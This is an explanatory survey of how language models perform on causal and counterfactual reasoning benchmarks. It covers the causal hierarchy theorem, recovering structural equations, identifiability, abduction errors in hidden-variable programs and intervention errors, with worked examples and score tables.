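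### Recovering the equations from experiments

Sometimes a solver has experimental results but no description of the mechanism. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) contains 1,300 problems of this kind. Each one shows tables of yes-or-no variables, recorded while certain variables were held fixed. The language model has to write a formula for every variable that depends on others, such as Y = not R. A program then runs the formulas on the experiments in the prompt and on others the model has not seen. Any formulas that reproduce the results count as correct, however they are written.

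These are the results for the 250 problems that do not reveal the order in which the variables influence each other:

| Solver | Fits every experiment shown (%) | Also predicts every new experiment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6 | 16.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Exact search program | 90.0 | 53.6 |
| Search based on bnlearn | 99.6 | 62.0 |

GPT-5.4 usually identified which variables influence which, with an F1 score of 0.891 for the arrows, but it got the complete set of arrows right in only 28% of problems. One missing arrow can make every prediction downstream of it wrong. Yang and colleagues' graph scores above 0.9 would therefore not guarantee a usable causal model even if their graphs had been hard to guess.

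Part of the difficulty is that the prompt does not always contain enough evidence to single out one SCM. The search programs almost always found formulas that fitted everything in the prompt, but about four times in ten those formulas failed on a new experiment, because several SCMs fitted the same results. A shortage of evidence does not explain all of the difficulty, though. Batzoglou added experiments until no known alternative SCM fitted the results, and the language models still did worse when the order of the variables was hidden than when the prompt gave it.

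The models had one attempt and no tools, and stronger models have appeared since. ReplaySCM also has no hidden variables that differ from case to case, so it tests whether a model can find the equations but does not test abduction.

### Whether the question has an answer

A causal question is *identifiable* if the available data and the assumed graph allow only one answer. It is not identifiable if two SCMs share the graph and produce the same data but give different answers. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests language models on both kinds of question. It generates an SCM, writes a story around its graph, and gives the model a data file along with the question. If the question is not identifiable, only abstaining counts as correct.

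One of their stories concerns farmers who receive a subsidy for irrigating their fields. Irrigation increases soil erosion. Farmers with permeable soil are more likely to irrigate, and permeable soil also erodes less, but nobody has measured permeability, so comparing irrigated with unirrigated fields is misleading. The subsidy affects erosion only through irrigation, which makes it what statisticians call an instrument. It can be used to estimate the effect of irrigation, but only for farmers whose decision it changes. Farmers who would irrigate anyway may have soil that reacts quite differently, so the average effect across all farmers can't be determined without a further assumption, for example that irrigation affects every field equally.

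All twelve models that Leban and colleagues tested extracted the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. Their most common reasoning error was to treat a question as identifiable when it was not, usually because of an instrumental variable. Some models answered nearly every identifiable question correctly but abstained on only about half of the unidentifiable ones. GPT-6 Astra was the best at deciding whether to answer or abstain. It passed 96.1% of the tasks graded right or wrong on an exam modelled on real datasets, and 90.4% on a harder exam. The other models passed 59% to 81% on the first exam and 47% to 85% on the second.

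Leban and colleagues check identifiability separately for counterfactual (rung 3) questions, because a graph that is enough to identify a treatment's average effect may not be enough to identify the answers to these questions.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The gap between the rungs exists for almost all SCMs, not just in particular stories. Suppose the true SCM is M, and consider all the SCMs that agree with M on every rung 2 question, so no experiment of any size can tell them apart from M. If they also agree with M on every rung 3 question, then the third rung collapses into the second for M. The second rung can collapse into the first in the same way. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the SCMs for which either collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, a result called the causal hierarchy theorem. An SCM drawn at random has probability zero of being one of them, just as a random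 number between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being exactly one half.

Two populations of patients illustrate the theorem. In both, a coin toss decides who gets the drug.

| Type: the patient recovers... | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| either way | 0 | 0.4 |
| only with the drug | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| only without the drug | 0.4 | 0 |
| never | 0 | 0.4 |
| **Recovery with the drug** | 0.6 | 0.6 |
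| **Recovery without the drug** | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A trial gives identical results in A and B, but they differ in the chance that a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. In A, the chance is 0, because everyone who recovers with the drug needs it. In B, 60% of patients recover with the drug and 40% would recover with or without it, so the chance is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3.

Many other populations fit the same trial results. Let *a* be the share who recover either way. The other shares are then 0.6 − *a*, 0.4 − *a* and *a*, in the order of the table. None of them can be negative, so *a* lies between 0 and 0.4, and the counterfactual answer, *a* / 0.6, lies between 0 and 2/3. Enrolling a million more patients would estimate the 0.6 and the 0.4 more precisely but would not narrow this range.

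For this question, the trial determines the answer only when one of the two recovery rates is exactly 0 or exactly 1, which is why the exceptions have measure zero. If nobody recovered without the drug, *a* would have to be 0 and the answer would be certain. If everybody recovered with the drug, nobody could be of the type "never" or "only without the drug", and the answer would again be certain.

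Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, proved a related theorem with a different, topological notion of size. They showed that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only for a "meager" (negligibly small) set of SCMs.

Causal inference is still possible with assumptions, and one can be enough. If the drug never prevents a recovery, the type "only without the drug" has a share of 0, so *a* is 0.4 and the answer is 2/3. *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on the ladder from Pearl's university, says that computing a counterfactual requires structural equations "or properties of such models", and the assumption that the drug never prevents a recovery is such a property. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* gives a full account of which counterfactual probabilities can be computed from experiments and which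 ones no method can obtain from the lower rungs.

### Whether the theorem limits models trained on text

Language models can answer some causal questions correctly, even though they learn from text without running experiments. Learning this way looks like rung 1, so the theorem seems to imply that they cannot answer questions on rungs 2 and 3. A researcher on Microsoft's *AI Frontiers* podcast recalled expecting this, thinking that causal questions need data from interventions and that language models have only observations. ChatGPT then correctly answered that smoking causes lung cancer and that lung cancer does not cause smoking.

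The inference is weak because "data" in the theorem means records of the variables themselves, such as a table of who took the drug and who recovered. Text contains such records, but it also contains sentences like "this drug never makes the illness worse". Anyone who reads that sentence and the trial results can work out the 2/3.

Pearl accepted this point in an interview with his co-author, published in the magazine of the American Statistical Association (Mackenzie, 2023, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*). Mackenzie asked whether AI was still on the lowest rung of the ladder, as their book had claimed five years earlier. Pearl replied that the ladder's restrictions no longer hold, because "text may contain information on levels two and three". He said he had overlooked this possibility and had to reconsider his proof. He had also asked ChatGPT whether the prisoner in the firing squad example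 would have lived had one rifleman not fired. After some digressions and several prompts, it gave an answer that he graded A+.

He did not conclude that ChatGPT reasons causally, because in his view it has no causal model of its own into which it could fit new knowledge. For a problem about inoculations with the same structure as the firing squad, a user would have to prompt it from scratch.

#### Causal parrots

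*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal account of how a text-trained model could be right about causes without understanding them. Its example is the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates. In a simplified version, wealth is the common cause of both. A country is rich with probability 1/2. A rich country has high chocolate consumption with probability 1/2 and, independently, many laureates with probability 1/2. A poor country has neither.

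Among countries that eat a lot of chocolate, half have many laureates, so P(many laureates | much chocolate) = 1/2. If somebody made every country eat a lot of chocolate, a quarter would have many laureates, the same share as now. A reader can't tell from a table of chocolate and laureates which number answers the question about an intervention, but can tell from an encyclopedia article explaining that wealth drives both. Zečević and colleagues treat such articles as the output of another SCM, a "meta SCM", whose variables are facts about the causes in the SCM of wealth, chocolate and laureates. A language model that reads the articles only observes the meta SCM, but it picks up answers to rung 2 questions about chocolate.

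"Causal Parrots" conjectures that language models answer causal questions correctly only by repeating facts from their training data, which they do because it lowers the training error. According to the paper, a proof would require finding the meta SCM behind the training text, showing that the causal facts are the answers that minimize training error, and showing that models give those answers. The paper describes the first two steps as infeasible or extremely difficult and tests only the third.

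The tests are small by current standards. On twenty questions of the kind "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", GPT-3 scored 45%, and two other models of the time scored 50% and 20%. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got all twenty right. The other two improved to 75% and 80%, largely by answering almost every question the same way, and always answering yes would score 75%. GPT-4 scored 100% without examples. Zečević and colleagues think this may be because their questions were already public when OpenAI trained it.

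A deeper problem with the conjecture is that it combines a claim about where causal knowledge comes from with a claim about what a model can do with it. Doctors also learn most of what they know about drugs from books, yet they can answer new questions about patients. In the chocolate example, the article supplies the graph but not the number 1/4. A reader has to work out that forcing countries to eat chocolate doesn't affect their laureates, so the answer is the overall rate. If a language model can do this for a graph it has never seen, it is doing more than repeating a fact.

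Newly generated problems can test whether a model relies on recalled knowledge, because no text contains their answers. Pearl's remark about inoculations implies that skill on such problems will not transfer from one story to another with the same structure. On CLadder, GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored between 94.1% and 95.2% on every set of stories, including those that use nonsense words or contradict common sense. The shortcuts that Clarke and colleagues found weaken this evidence, since they work for any story. *CausalDS* generates new graphs, equations and stories. Its results stayed stable when Leban and colleagues changed only the story and the names of the variables. GPT-6 Astra's results on *CausalDS* are hard to explain as recitation of causal facts.

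A model that follows a textbook method for computing counterfactuals isn't necessarily unreliable. A defender of the parrot view could still say that the model is repeating something it has read, but the same would be true of every student who learned the three steps from Pearl's book.

### Supplying the causal model for an everyday question

For the aspirin question, the language model needs more than the fact that aspirin relieves headaches. Suppose it remembers a trial in which 60% of headaches went away within two hours with aspirin and 40% with a placebo. These are the numbers of populations A and B. If the person who asks resembles the people in the trial, the model can defend several answers, depending on the causal model it adopts:

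- Between 0 and 2/3, if it relies on the trial alone.
- Exactly 2/3, if it adds that aspirin never keeps a headache going that would otherwise have stopped.
- Less than 2/3, if it recalls that painkillers sometimes cause headaches.

An answer of 40% suggests that the language model skipped abduction, because 40% is the rate for people in general without aspirin. An answer of 1/2 doesn't show that any step failed, because a solver who accounts for the side effects can reach it by carrying out all three steps correctly. To find out which causal model the solver used, a tester has to ask for its assumptions, or state them in the prompt and ask the question again.

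## Errors in abduction

A solver that answers the aspirin question with 40% has ignored what happened to the person asking. Abduction can also fail in other ways, even when nobody disputes the causal model. One example uses one of the test programs that Vashishtha and colleagues print. The program takes a number x and a hidden whole number r, and runs a loop x times with a counter that starts at 0. On each pass, it adds r and the counter to a first sum, and twice the counter to a second sum. If the first sum is then larger than the second, it subtracts 5 from the first. At the end, it adds the two sums, divides by 5 and drops the remainder. With x = 10, the program returned 36. What would it have returned with x = 8?

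| r | Output for x = 10 | Output for x = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31 | 19 |
| 4 | 33 | 21 |
| 5 | 34 | 21 |
| 6 | 34 | 21 |
| 7 | 35 | 22 |
| 8 | 35 | 21 |
| 9 | 36 | 23 |
| 10 | 37 | 24 |

Only r = 9 gives 36, so the answer is 23. A solver that ignores the 36 cannot tell which row of the table applies. A solver that makes up a value, say r = 3, answers 19. A single check would expose the mistake, because r = 3 gives 31 for x = 10, not 36.

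If the program had returned 35 instead, r could be 7 or 8, and the output for x = 8 could be 22 or 21. A solver that stops at the first value of r that fits reports only 22. A solver can also correctly infer that r is 9 but then go through the new loop without adding r, which gives 16.

### How the programs were made

Vashishtha and colleagues wanted many programs that differ in structure as well as in their numbers, so they had Claude Sonnet 4 draft templates with blanks and code to fill the blanks, and checked both by hand. Some blanks hold a single operator or number. Others hold a whole block, such as a condition, the body of a branch or the return statement, so one template can produce programs that work quite differently. The researchers ran each program on random inputs to make sure it worked, and removed programs whose structure was too similar to another's.

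The evaluation has four types of program:

- 500 short if-else programs, with at most one condition nested inside another;
- 480 long if-else programs, with deeper nesting;
- 575 programs with three hidden variables, which also contain simple "for" loops;
- 480 programs with "while" loops, like the one above.

Each prompt shows the program, one observed call with its output, and a new value of x. The model has to work out what the output could have been with the new x and everything else unchanged. Some programs end with a modulo, as in the earlier remainder example, so several outputs can be correct and the model may list more than one. In the interventional version, the prompt also includes the hidden values.

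The prompt tells the model to reason without running code. With a Python interpreter, a model could write a short loop over r and read off the answers, so the test would mostly measure programming. But the ban also makes trying values laborious, because testing one value of r in the program above means writing out ten passes through the loop. Vashishtha and colleagues allowed each response up to 16,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models produce text) and averaged the scores of three responses to each question.

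### What the models scored

These are exact-match scores, in percent, with the values of r hidden. The bottom three models were trained to write long reasoning traces.

| Model | Short if-else | Long if-else | Three hidden variables | While loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 32.9 | 41.7 | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.6 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 46.9 |
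| QwQ-32B | 54.9 | 73.0 | 41.3 | 58.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 69.1 | 77.9 | 47.9 | 63.1 |
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 90.2 | 42.3 | 74.4 |

Vashishtha and colleagues report that strong models, such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, lose 25 to 40 points, but the loss can't be that large for every type of program. On long if-else programs, o4-mini scores 90.2 with r hidden, so stating r could add at most 9.8 points. On programs with three hidden variables, stating them could add up to 57.7 points. They also report that reasoning models do almost perfectly on the interventional programs but score less than half on the counterfactual ones. However, o4-mini and QwQ-32B score that low only on the counterfactual programs with three hidden variables.

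On short if-else programs, GPT-4o's F1 was 50.6 and its exact match was 25.6. A completely correct answer adds the same amount to both averages, so the 25-point gap comes entirely from partly correct answers. GPT-4o often listed some of the valid outputs but left out others or added wrong ones. This could happen if it kept only one candidate where several fit, or if it listed too many. On programs with three hidden variables, the gap was only 3.1 points, so its answers were mostly either completely right or completely wrong.

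#### What else makes the hidden version harder

The low scores on three hidden variables are hard to attribute to abduction alone. If each variable can take seven values, a solver that tries every combination has 7 cases to check with one hidden variable and 343 with three. GPT-4o trails o4-mini by 70 points on while loops but by less than one point on programs with three hidden variables, and Claude Sonnet 4 beats o4-mini by 16 points on the latter. o4-mini should have kept its lead if these programs only required more of the same skill. It may have run out of tokens while searching, but this cannot be confirmed from the scores.

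Another possible reason is that the sample prompts give no range for the hidden values. This is harmless in the while-loop program, where only r = 9 fits. With more unknowns, the range can change the correct answer. Suppose a program returns (x + r1) × r2 and gave 60 for x = 10. Among positive whole numbers, r1 could be 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50, with r2 equal to 5, 4, 3, 2 or 1. For x = 11, these five pairs give 65, 64, 63, 62 and 61. If the answer key allows only hidden values up to 10, it contains just 65, 64 and 63, and a solver that lists all five results fails the exact match even though its reasoning is sound.

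Programs with while loops are difficult for a different reason. Most of the models without long reasoning traces scored below 10% on them, yet could score above 70% when the prompt stated r. Usually no simple equation gives r from the output, because the program may subtract 5 on some passes and not on others. A solver has to guess a value, work through the whole loop, and adjust the guess. A model may correctly try to infer r and still make an arithmetic error in fifty lines of addition.

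The catering bill and the other word problems avoid most of this extra work, because a solver can often find the unknown with one subtraction. Accuracy drops less on these problems, with GPT-4o's drop of 24.5 points the largest. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 95.1% to 82.2%, and Qwen2.5-72B from 79.7% to 73.1%. These drops are probably closer to how much abduction itself lowers accuracy, although some of the problems can be solved without finding the hidden value.

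### What the reasoning traces contain

Vashishtha and colleagues found three typical failures in the models' traces: trying every possible hidden value, assuming an arbitrary value, and splitting the problem into unnecessary cases. In their examples, the model must work out what a program that returned 120 for x = 15 would have returned for x = 12. If the arithmetic in the traces describes the program correctly, the program divides 2r + 1 by 3, where r is the hidden value, drops the remainder to get q, and returns x × q + x. The output of 120 means that q is 7, so r is 10 or 11. Either value gives 96 for x = 12.

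In one trace, the model assumes that r is 3, on the grounds that the problem would otherwise be too complex. This makes q equal to 2 and the answer 36. This is a clear failure of abduction because r = 3 gives 45 for x = 15, which contradicts the observation.

Another trace starts correctly by trying r = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the output is 120, but it stops at r = 10 without checking whether 11 also fits. The early stop does no harm here. If the while-loop program had returned 35, the trace would have missed one of the two answers.

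The remaining trace branches on whether r is positive, whether an inner loop stops after one pass or two, and what remainder 2r + 1 leaves. This is laborious, but each distinction could be part of a valid solution. So only one of the three failures, assuming a value, is wrong in itself.

#### Model size and planning

The judge, o4-mini, rated the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model higher on planning than the 32-billion one for three of the four program types, and higher than the 72-billion one for long if-else programs and while loops. Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that making a model larger improves its calculations but not its abduction.

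This conclusion is weakened by the rubric, which gives low planning ratings for trying every r. If larger models use this method more often and more accurately, their planning ratings will fall while their answers improve. Another problem is that the judge, o4-mini, was also one of the models under test. It gave an incomplete or wrong set of answers for 58% of the programs with three hidden variables, so it may not reliably judge how such problems should be solved, even with the correct answers in its prompt.

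The word problems suggest the opposite conclusion about size. The last column gives the rough success rate for abduction, calculated as before:

| Qwen2.5 model | Value stated (%) | Value hidden (%) | Hidden ÷ stated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 18.4 | 9.0 | 49 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 22.0 | 55 |
| 7B | 60.4 | 39.0 | 65 |
| 32B | 88.5 | 73.1 | 83 |
| 72B | 79.7 | 73.1 | 92 |

The rate rises with each increase in model size. Part of the rise may come from larger models finding shortcuts, such as multiplying the whole bill by 11/6. But nothing in the table suggests that abduction stays the same while calculation improves, and its figures don't depend on anyone's judgement of what makes a good plan.

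Vashishtha and colleagues presented the work at ICLR in 2026, giving the same range for the drop and the same two models as examples. The models in their tables are all from 2025 or earlier. They also trained small Qwen models on such programs, which raised the models' scores and, with reinforcement learning, their planning ratings.

### Holding on to the first explanation

A solver who stops at the first r that fits is like an investigator who settles on a suspect early and never considers anyone else. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on 27 sets of problems about finding explanations, including medical diagnosis, crime stories and computer system failures. They use "abduction" in Peirce's sense, so the problems don't include probabilities for hidden variables.

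In one set of cases, the model has to identify which group of hackers carried out an attack. The evidence arrives in four to six instalments, usually of four items each, such as the group's motives, techniques and past incidents. After each instalment, the model names a group. Salimi and colleagues ran 50 cases with each of the eight models. In 78.5% of these 400 episodes, the model named the same group every time.

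Models usually chose the wrong group at first. The accuracy figures imply that they did so in 326 episodes and ended with the right group in only 7 of those. In two other episodes, a model changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy rose from 40% at the first instalment to 44% at the last, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 24% to 30%. The other six models' accuracy did not change. The smallest, Qwen3.5-2B, changed its answer in 48% of its episodes and was never right.

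Salimi and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, meaning that models settle on an explanation from the first evidence and do not update it. Some features of the experiment make anchoring more likely. The researchers switched off the models' native reasoning, or minimized it for Gemini, where it can't be switched off, so the models had to name a group without first comparing the alternatives. The prompt also contained the model's own earlier answers, which may have encouraged it to repeat them. A model that has never learned about the right group also can't switch to it, regardless of the evidence. Each episode ran only once. The result applies to models that answer immediately, and the same models might revise more often if they could reason first.

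Other parts of the benchmark support the idea that models have trouble considering several explanations at once. On average, the models scored 10.6 points lower when several of the offered explanations could be correct than when only one could. They also did much worse at writing explanations than at choosing them. On ART, a set of short everyday stories, they averaged 84.5% when choosing the better of the offered explanations and 38.2% when writing one. A solver working on the headache question from stored knowledge also has to produce its own explanations, because it has no list of possible causes to choose from.

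On problems that supplied all the evidence at once, traces that led to wrong answers mentioned 61% of the observations, against 72% for traces that led to correct answers. They also kept the correct explanation under consideration about half as often, but the judge that measured this knew the correct explanation, so this difference partly restates that the answers were wrong. Small models can use far less of the evidence. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) found in *CEDAR-GRPO* that the traces of a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 covered only 33.1% of the observed details, or 52.9% after training aimed at this weakness.

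### Newer models on rung 3 questions

Tests of more recent models on rung 3 questions tend not to separate abduction from the other steps, but some record errors that resemble failures of abduction. *CausalT5k* (2026) sorts wrong answers by type. One is "hallucination", where the answer relies on a causal mechanism the story doesn't contain. The solver is then adding an equation to the causal model, which goes further than making up a value for r. Another is "over-hedging", where the answer says the outcome depends on unstated conditions when the story determines it.

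| Model | Correct (%) | Invented a mechanism (%) | Over-hedged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5 | 27.5 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 31.0 | 34.0 | 8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 71.5 | 3.5 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.0 | 8.0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.5 | 5.5 | 15 |

The larger models invent much less and hedge more. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports far more extreme hedging on a test of 100 counterfactual claims, which a model can call valid, invalid or conditional. GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92% of the time. It rejected 20% of the invalid claims, while the older GPT-4 Turbo rejected 75%.

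A solver that hedges when the evidence settles the matter has failed at abduction, as has one that makes up a value, because it has not used what the evidence shows about the hidden circumstances. But a hedge can also be correct. For the person whose headache went away after an aspirin, the trial results alone allow any probability between 0 and 2/3, so "it depends" is a better answer than a confident yes or no. The claims in this test are stories with *implied* causal constraints, and a model that does not assume an unstated constraint will look evasive to a grader who considers it obvious. Justified caution may explain some of the 92%, but not all of it, since many of the claims have a definite label.

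Still newer models have answered the open-ended what-if questions of Wang and colleagues. GPT-5.5 had the best final score, 64.62, and Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 59.11. All six models did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because stable mechanisms govern the consequences in such scenarios. Abduction may be another reason, because questions about physical laws need evidence from the past less often than historical and social ones do. The scores cannot distinguish the two explanations, because no version of the questions states the hidden conditions.

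### Whether a network can infer a hidden value

A network might infer a hidden value without writing it in its reasoning trace. To test whether networks can learn to do this, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences of numbers. Each sequence contains pairs (x, y) that follow the rule y = βx + u, where the slope β is the same for every pair in the sequence and the noise u is different for each pair. The sequence ends with a pointer to one of the pairs and a new value of x, and the network has to predict what y would have been for that pair with the new x.

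Suppose β is 2 and the pointer indicates the pair (3, 7). Then u is 7 − 2·3 = 1, and for x = 5 the answer is 2·5 + 1 = 11. The network is given neither β nor u, so it has to estimate β from all the pairs and combine that estimate with the indicated pair to find u. A network that learned only the general relationship between x and y could not tell this pair's noise from any other's.

Miller and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and three types of recurrent network, an older design. All four learned the task. The transformer had the lowest error and needed the fewest example pairs. It also did well with curved relationships and with noise that is multiplied instead of added, where its squared error was about 18 to 70 times smaller than the variance of the correct answers.

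Miller and colleagues removed the transformer's attention layers, which carry information from one position in a sequence to another, to see which parts of the network were responsible. Without them, the error stayed as high as if the network had always predicted the average. This was almost bound to happen, because a transformer without attention can't use the example pairs when it produces its answer. Their comparison of depths is more informative. They gave four networks eight attention heads each (the units that look up earlier positions), spread over one, two, four or eight layers. The deeper networks did better. The single-layer network did no better with 50 example pairs than with one, which suggests that it couldn't estimate the slope from the examples. The task seems to need several operations in sequence, as the formula suggests.

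The slope and noise in each training sequence came from a distribution with its own hidden parameter. Networks trained on a greater variety of these parameters also made smaller errors, even on sequences from a different distribution.

A network can have low error without representing u anywhere, because the correct answer is also y + β × (new x − old x), which in the example is 7 + 2 × 2 = 11. This calculation starts from the observed result and adds the effect of the change, as a solver can do with Ravi's flat delivery fee. Miller and colleagues prove more generally that in such models counterfactual reasoning reduces to a transformation of the observed values. When the noise is multiplicative, the network doesn't need the slope, since the answer is y times the new x divided by the old x. The experiments do establish that the network uses the right pair and keeps that pair's hidden circumstances,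 which is all that the definition of a counterfactual requires.

A further experiment gave the networks one history of a population of predators and prey with random disturbances. They had to continue a second history with different starting numbers but the same disturbances, which meant carrying over a whole series of hidden values. The transformer had the highest error of the four network types, though the differences were within the margin of uncertainty.

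These networks learned one task from millions of examples, and none had read any text. The results show that a transformer can learn to carry hidden circumstances from an observed case to an imagined one, but they are weak evidence about how GPT-5.5 or Claude handles a question in words. The proof also assumes that, for a given x, each output comes from exactly one value of u, and a modulo operation breaks this assumption. Miller and colleagues call a counterfactual ill-defined when several values of u fit the observation, so their experiments leave out cases in which a solver has to keep several candidates. Pearl's procedure still gives each possible answer a probability in those cases.

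## Errors in intervention

After inferring the hidden circumstances, a solver has to change one variable and leave every other equation alone. The small model from *Backtracking Counterfactuals* shows how this can go wrong. With its hidden numbers fixed by abduction, Y is X + 1 and Z is X + Y − 1, and the actual values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2. What would Z have been if Y had been 3?

| What the solver does | X | Y | Z |
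|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces Y's equation with Y ← 3 and keeps the others | 1 | 3 | **3** |
| Rejects or forgets the premise | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Changes X too, so that Y's old equation gives 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Changes Y but leaves its effect, Z, as it was | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A solver that leaves Z at 2 has in effect added a second intervention, Z ← 2, that is not in the question. A solver that recomputes Z but gets the sum wrong has made a prediction error instead. A solver that changes X is backtracking, which Pearl's definition rules out. Forgetting the premise and leaving Z at 2 give the same value of Z, so a tester has to ask for Y as well to tell them apart.

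Another error is to treat the new value as an observation. In the patient example, a solver that does this answers 28%, the recovery rate among untreated patients, instead of 40%. For the patient who took the drug and recovered, the same error forces the solver to discard evidence, because nobody can observe a patient both taking the drug and not taking it.

An automatic check can also miss a forgotten premise. *Better Think Thrice* has a model answer a question, then a changed version, then a version in which a second change undoes the first. The model counts as consistent if its first and last answers agree. The check does not grade the second answer, so a model that ignored both changes would pass.

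### Applying the rule to a stated graph

*Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models answer correctly when an intervention cuts a variable off from its causes. The prompts listed the causal links among two or three variables, described an intervention on one of them, and asked whether one variable still causes a change in another. If A causes B and somebody sets B from outside, changing A no longer changes B. An answer counted only if the model also got the question right without the intervention.

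GPT-4-turbo scored between 93% and 100% on all eight combinations of graph and changed variable, and LLaMA-2 scored between 16% and 69%. GPT-4 did about equally well when the variables were random letters and when they were real causes and effects, where the intervention removed a link it had probably learned in training. Each combination used only fifteen samples of names, so a ten-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference. Still, by 2024 the strongest models could apply the rule when the prompt spelled out both the graph and the intervention.

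Yang and colleagues likewise found that models easily spot a stated change when that is their only task. They make errors when they have to keep track of the change while working through the rest of a problem.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

The best-known evidence comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023). Its tasks, such as adding in base 9, need no abduction, so an error must come from the intervention or the prediction.

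Wu and colleagues also asked an easier question about each altered rule, to check that the model had taken it in. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one. These are GPT-4's scores, in percent, when the prompt encouraged it to reason step by step:

| Task | Altered rule | Usual rule | Altered rule | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
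| Working out what a program returns | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

Guessing would get half the chess questions right, so GPT-4 lost almost all of its chess ability after the swap, even though it always passed the check. In all four tasks it understood the new rule at least nine times out of ten but often failed to follow it. Wang and colleagues found a similar failure, which they call premise drift, in answers to WhatIfBench.

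Part of the drop may occur because GPT-4 saw some bases less often in training. It scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, both of which programmers use, but 56.5% in base 11 and 38.6% in base 9, though the instructions were equally clear in each case. Scores were lower for longer numbers. With four digits, GPT-4 scored 83.4% in base 10 and 14.6% in base 9, as every extra digit is another chance to carry at ten as in base 10. Sixteen worked examples in the prompt raised the two-digit score in base 9 to 88.4%, so GPT-4 could do most of these sums when shown the method.

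#### Reasoning models on the same kind of task

Newer models write long reasoning traces, where they can check each carry. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight open-weight reasoning models addition and multiplication problems in base 7 and base 10, with one to ten digits. The base-7 prompts explained when to carry. Each model attempted every problem 32 times.

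In base-10 addition, every model solved every problem at least once. In base-7 multiplication, the models left an average of 40% of the problems unsolved after all 32 attempts. Many of these failures are probably calculation errors, because multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand takes a hundred small products, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. Single-digit sums are more revealing because they need little calculation. In base 7, 5 + 6 is 14, and a model that answers 11 has either ignored the base or failed to convert its result.

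The smallest model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, got 8% of three-digit base-7 additions right on its first attempt but solved 98% of them at least once in 32 attempts. If it had an 8% chance of solving each sum on every attempt, it would have solved about 93% at least once, so the results are consistent with a model that can do nearly all of these sums but usually makes a mistake. Long reasoning therefore hasn't eliminated these mistakes in small models. The eight models tested are well behind the best models of late 2026, and the results don't show whether those models still make such mistakes.

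### Premises that contradict stored facts

A counterfactual premise about the world contradicts facts the model learned in training, whereas a change of number base only changes a convention. To answer the question about the Eiffel Tower in an Italian Paris, the model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but keep using the fact that the tower is in Paris. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) tested both abilities in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, first on commercial models and then on small networks of their own.

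Yamin and colleagues gave the commercial models a one-line assumption followed by yes-or-no questions about causes. They tested GPT-4o with and without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, and a version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on 160 such questions with worked explanations. Guessing would score 50%.

| The assumption... | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
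| repeats a known fact | Excessive rain causes flooding. Does it cause infrastructure damage? | 90% to 100% |
| adds a new fact | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60% to 75%; about 90% after fine-tuning |
| contradicts a known fact | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand. Does it promote cactus growth? | Near 50%; slightly higher after fine-tuning |
| is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High; nearly 100% for GPT-5 |

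Yamin and colleagues conclude that models often rely on stored knowledge alone, but they report accuracy, not how often this happened. On the cactus question, stored knowledge leads to "no" and the assumption leads to "yes". If every contradictory item had this form, a model that always relied on stored knowledge would score 0%. A score near 50% suggests that the models followed the assumption about half the time, which fits Yamin and colleagues' description of the answers as swinging between the two.

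Some of these errors are debatable, because a careful reader could accept the prompt's assumption that rain makes deserts expand and still answer "no". The prompt does not rule out other facts about rain, such as that too much of it rots cacti, and one version even invites extrapolation beyond the context.

#### Why fine-tuning cost the networks their facts

Companies train language models to be factually accurate, which may make the models reluctant to accept false premises. To remove this influence, Yamin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on an invented world, a random network of entities joined by relations. The transformers learned single facts and then how to combine two of them, until they could answer questions that required combinations they had never seen.

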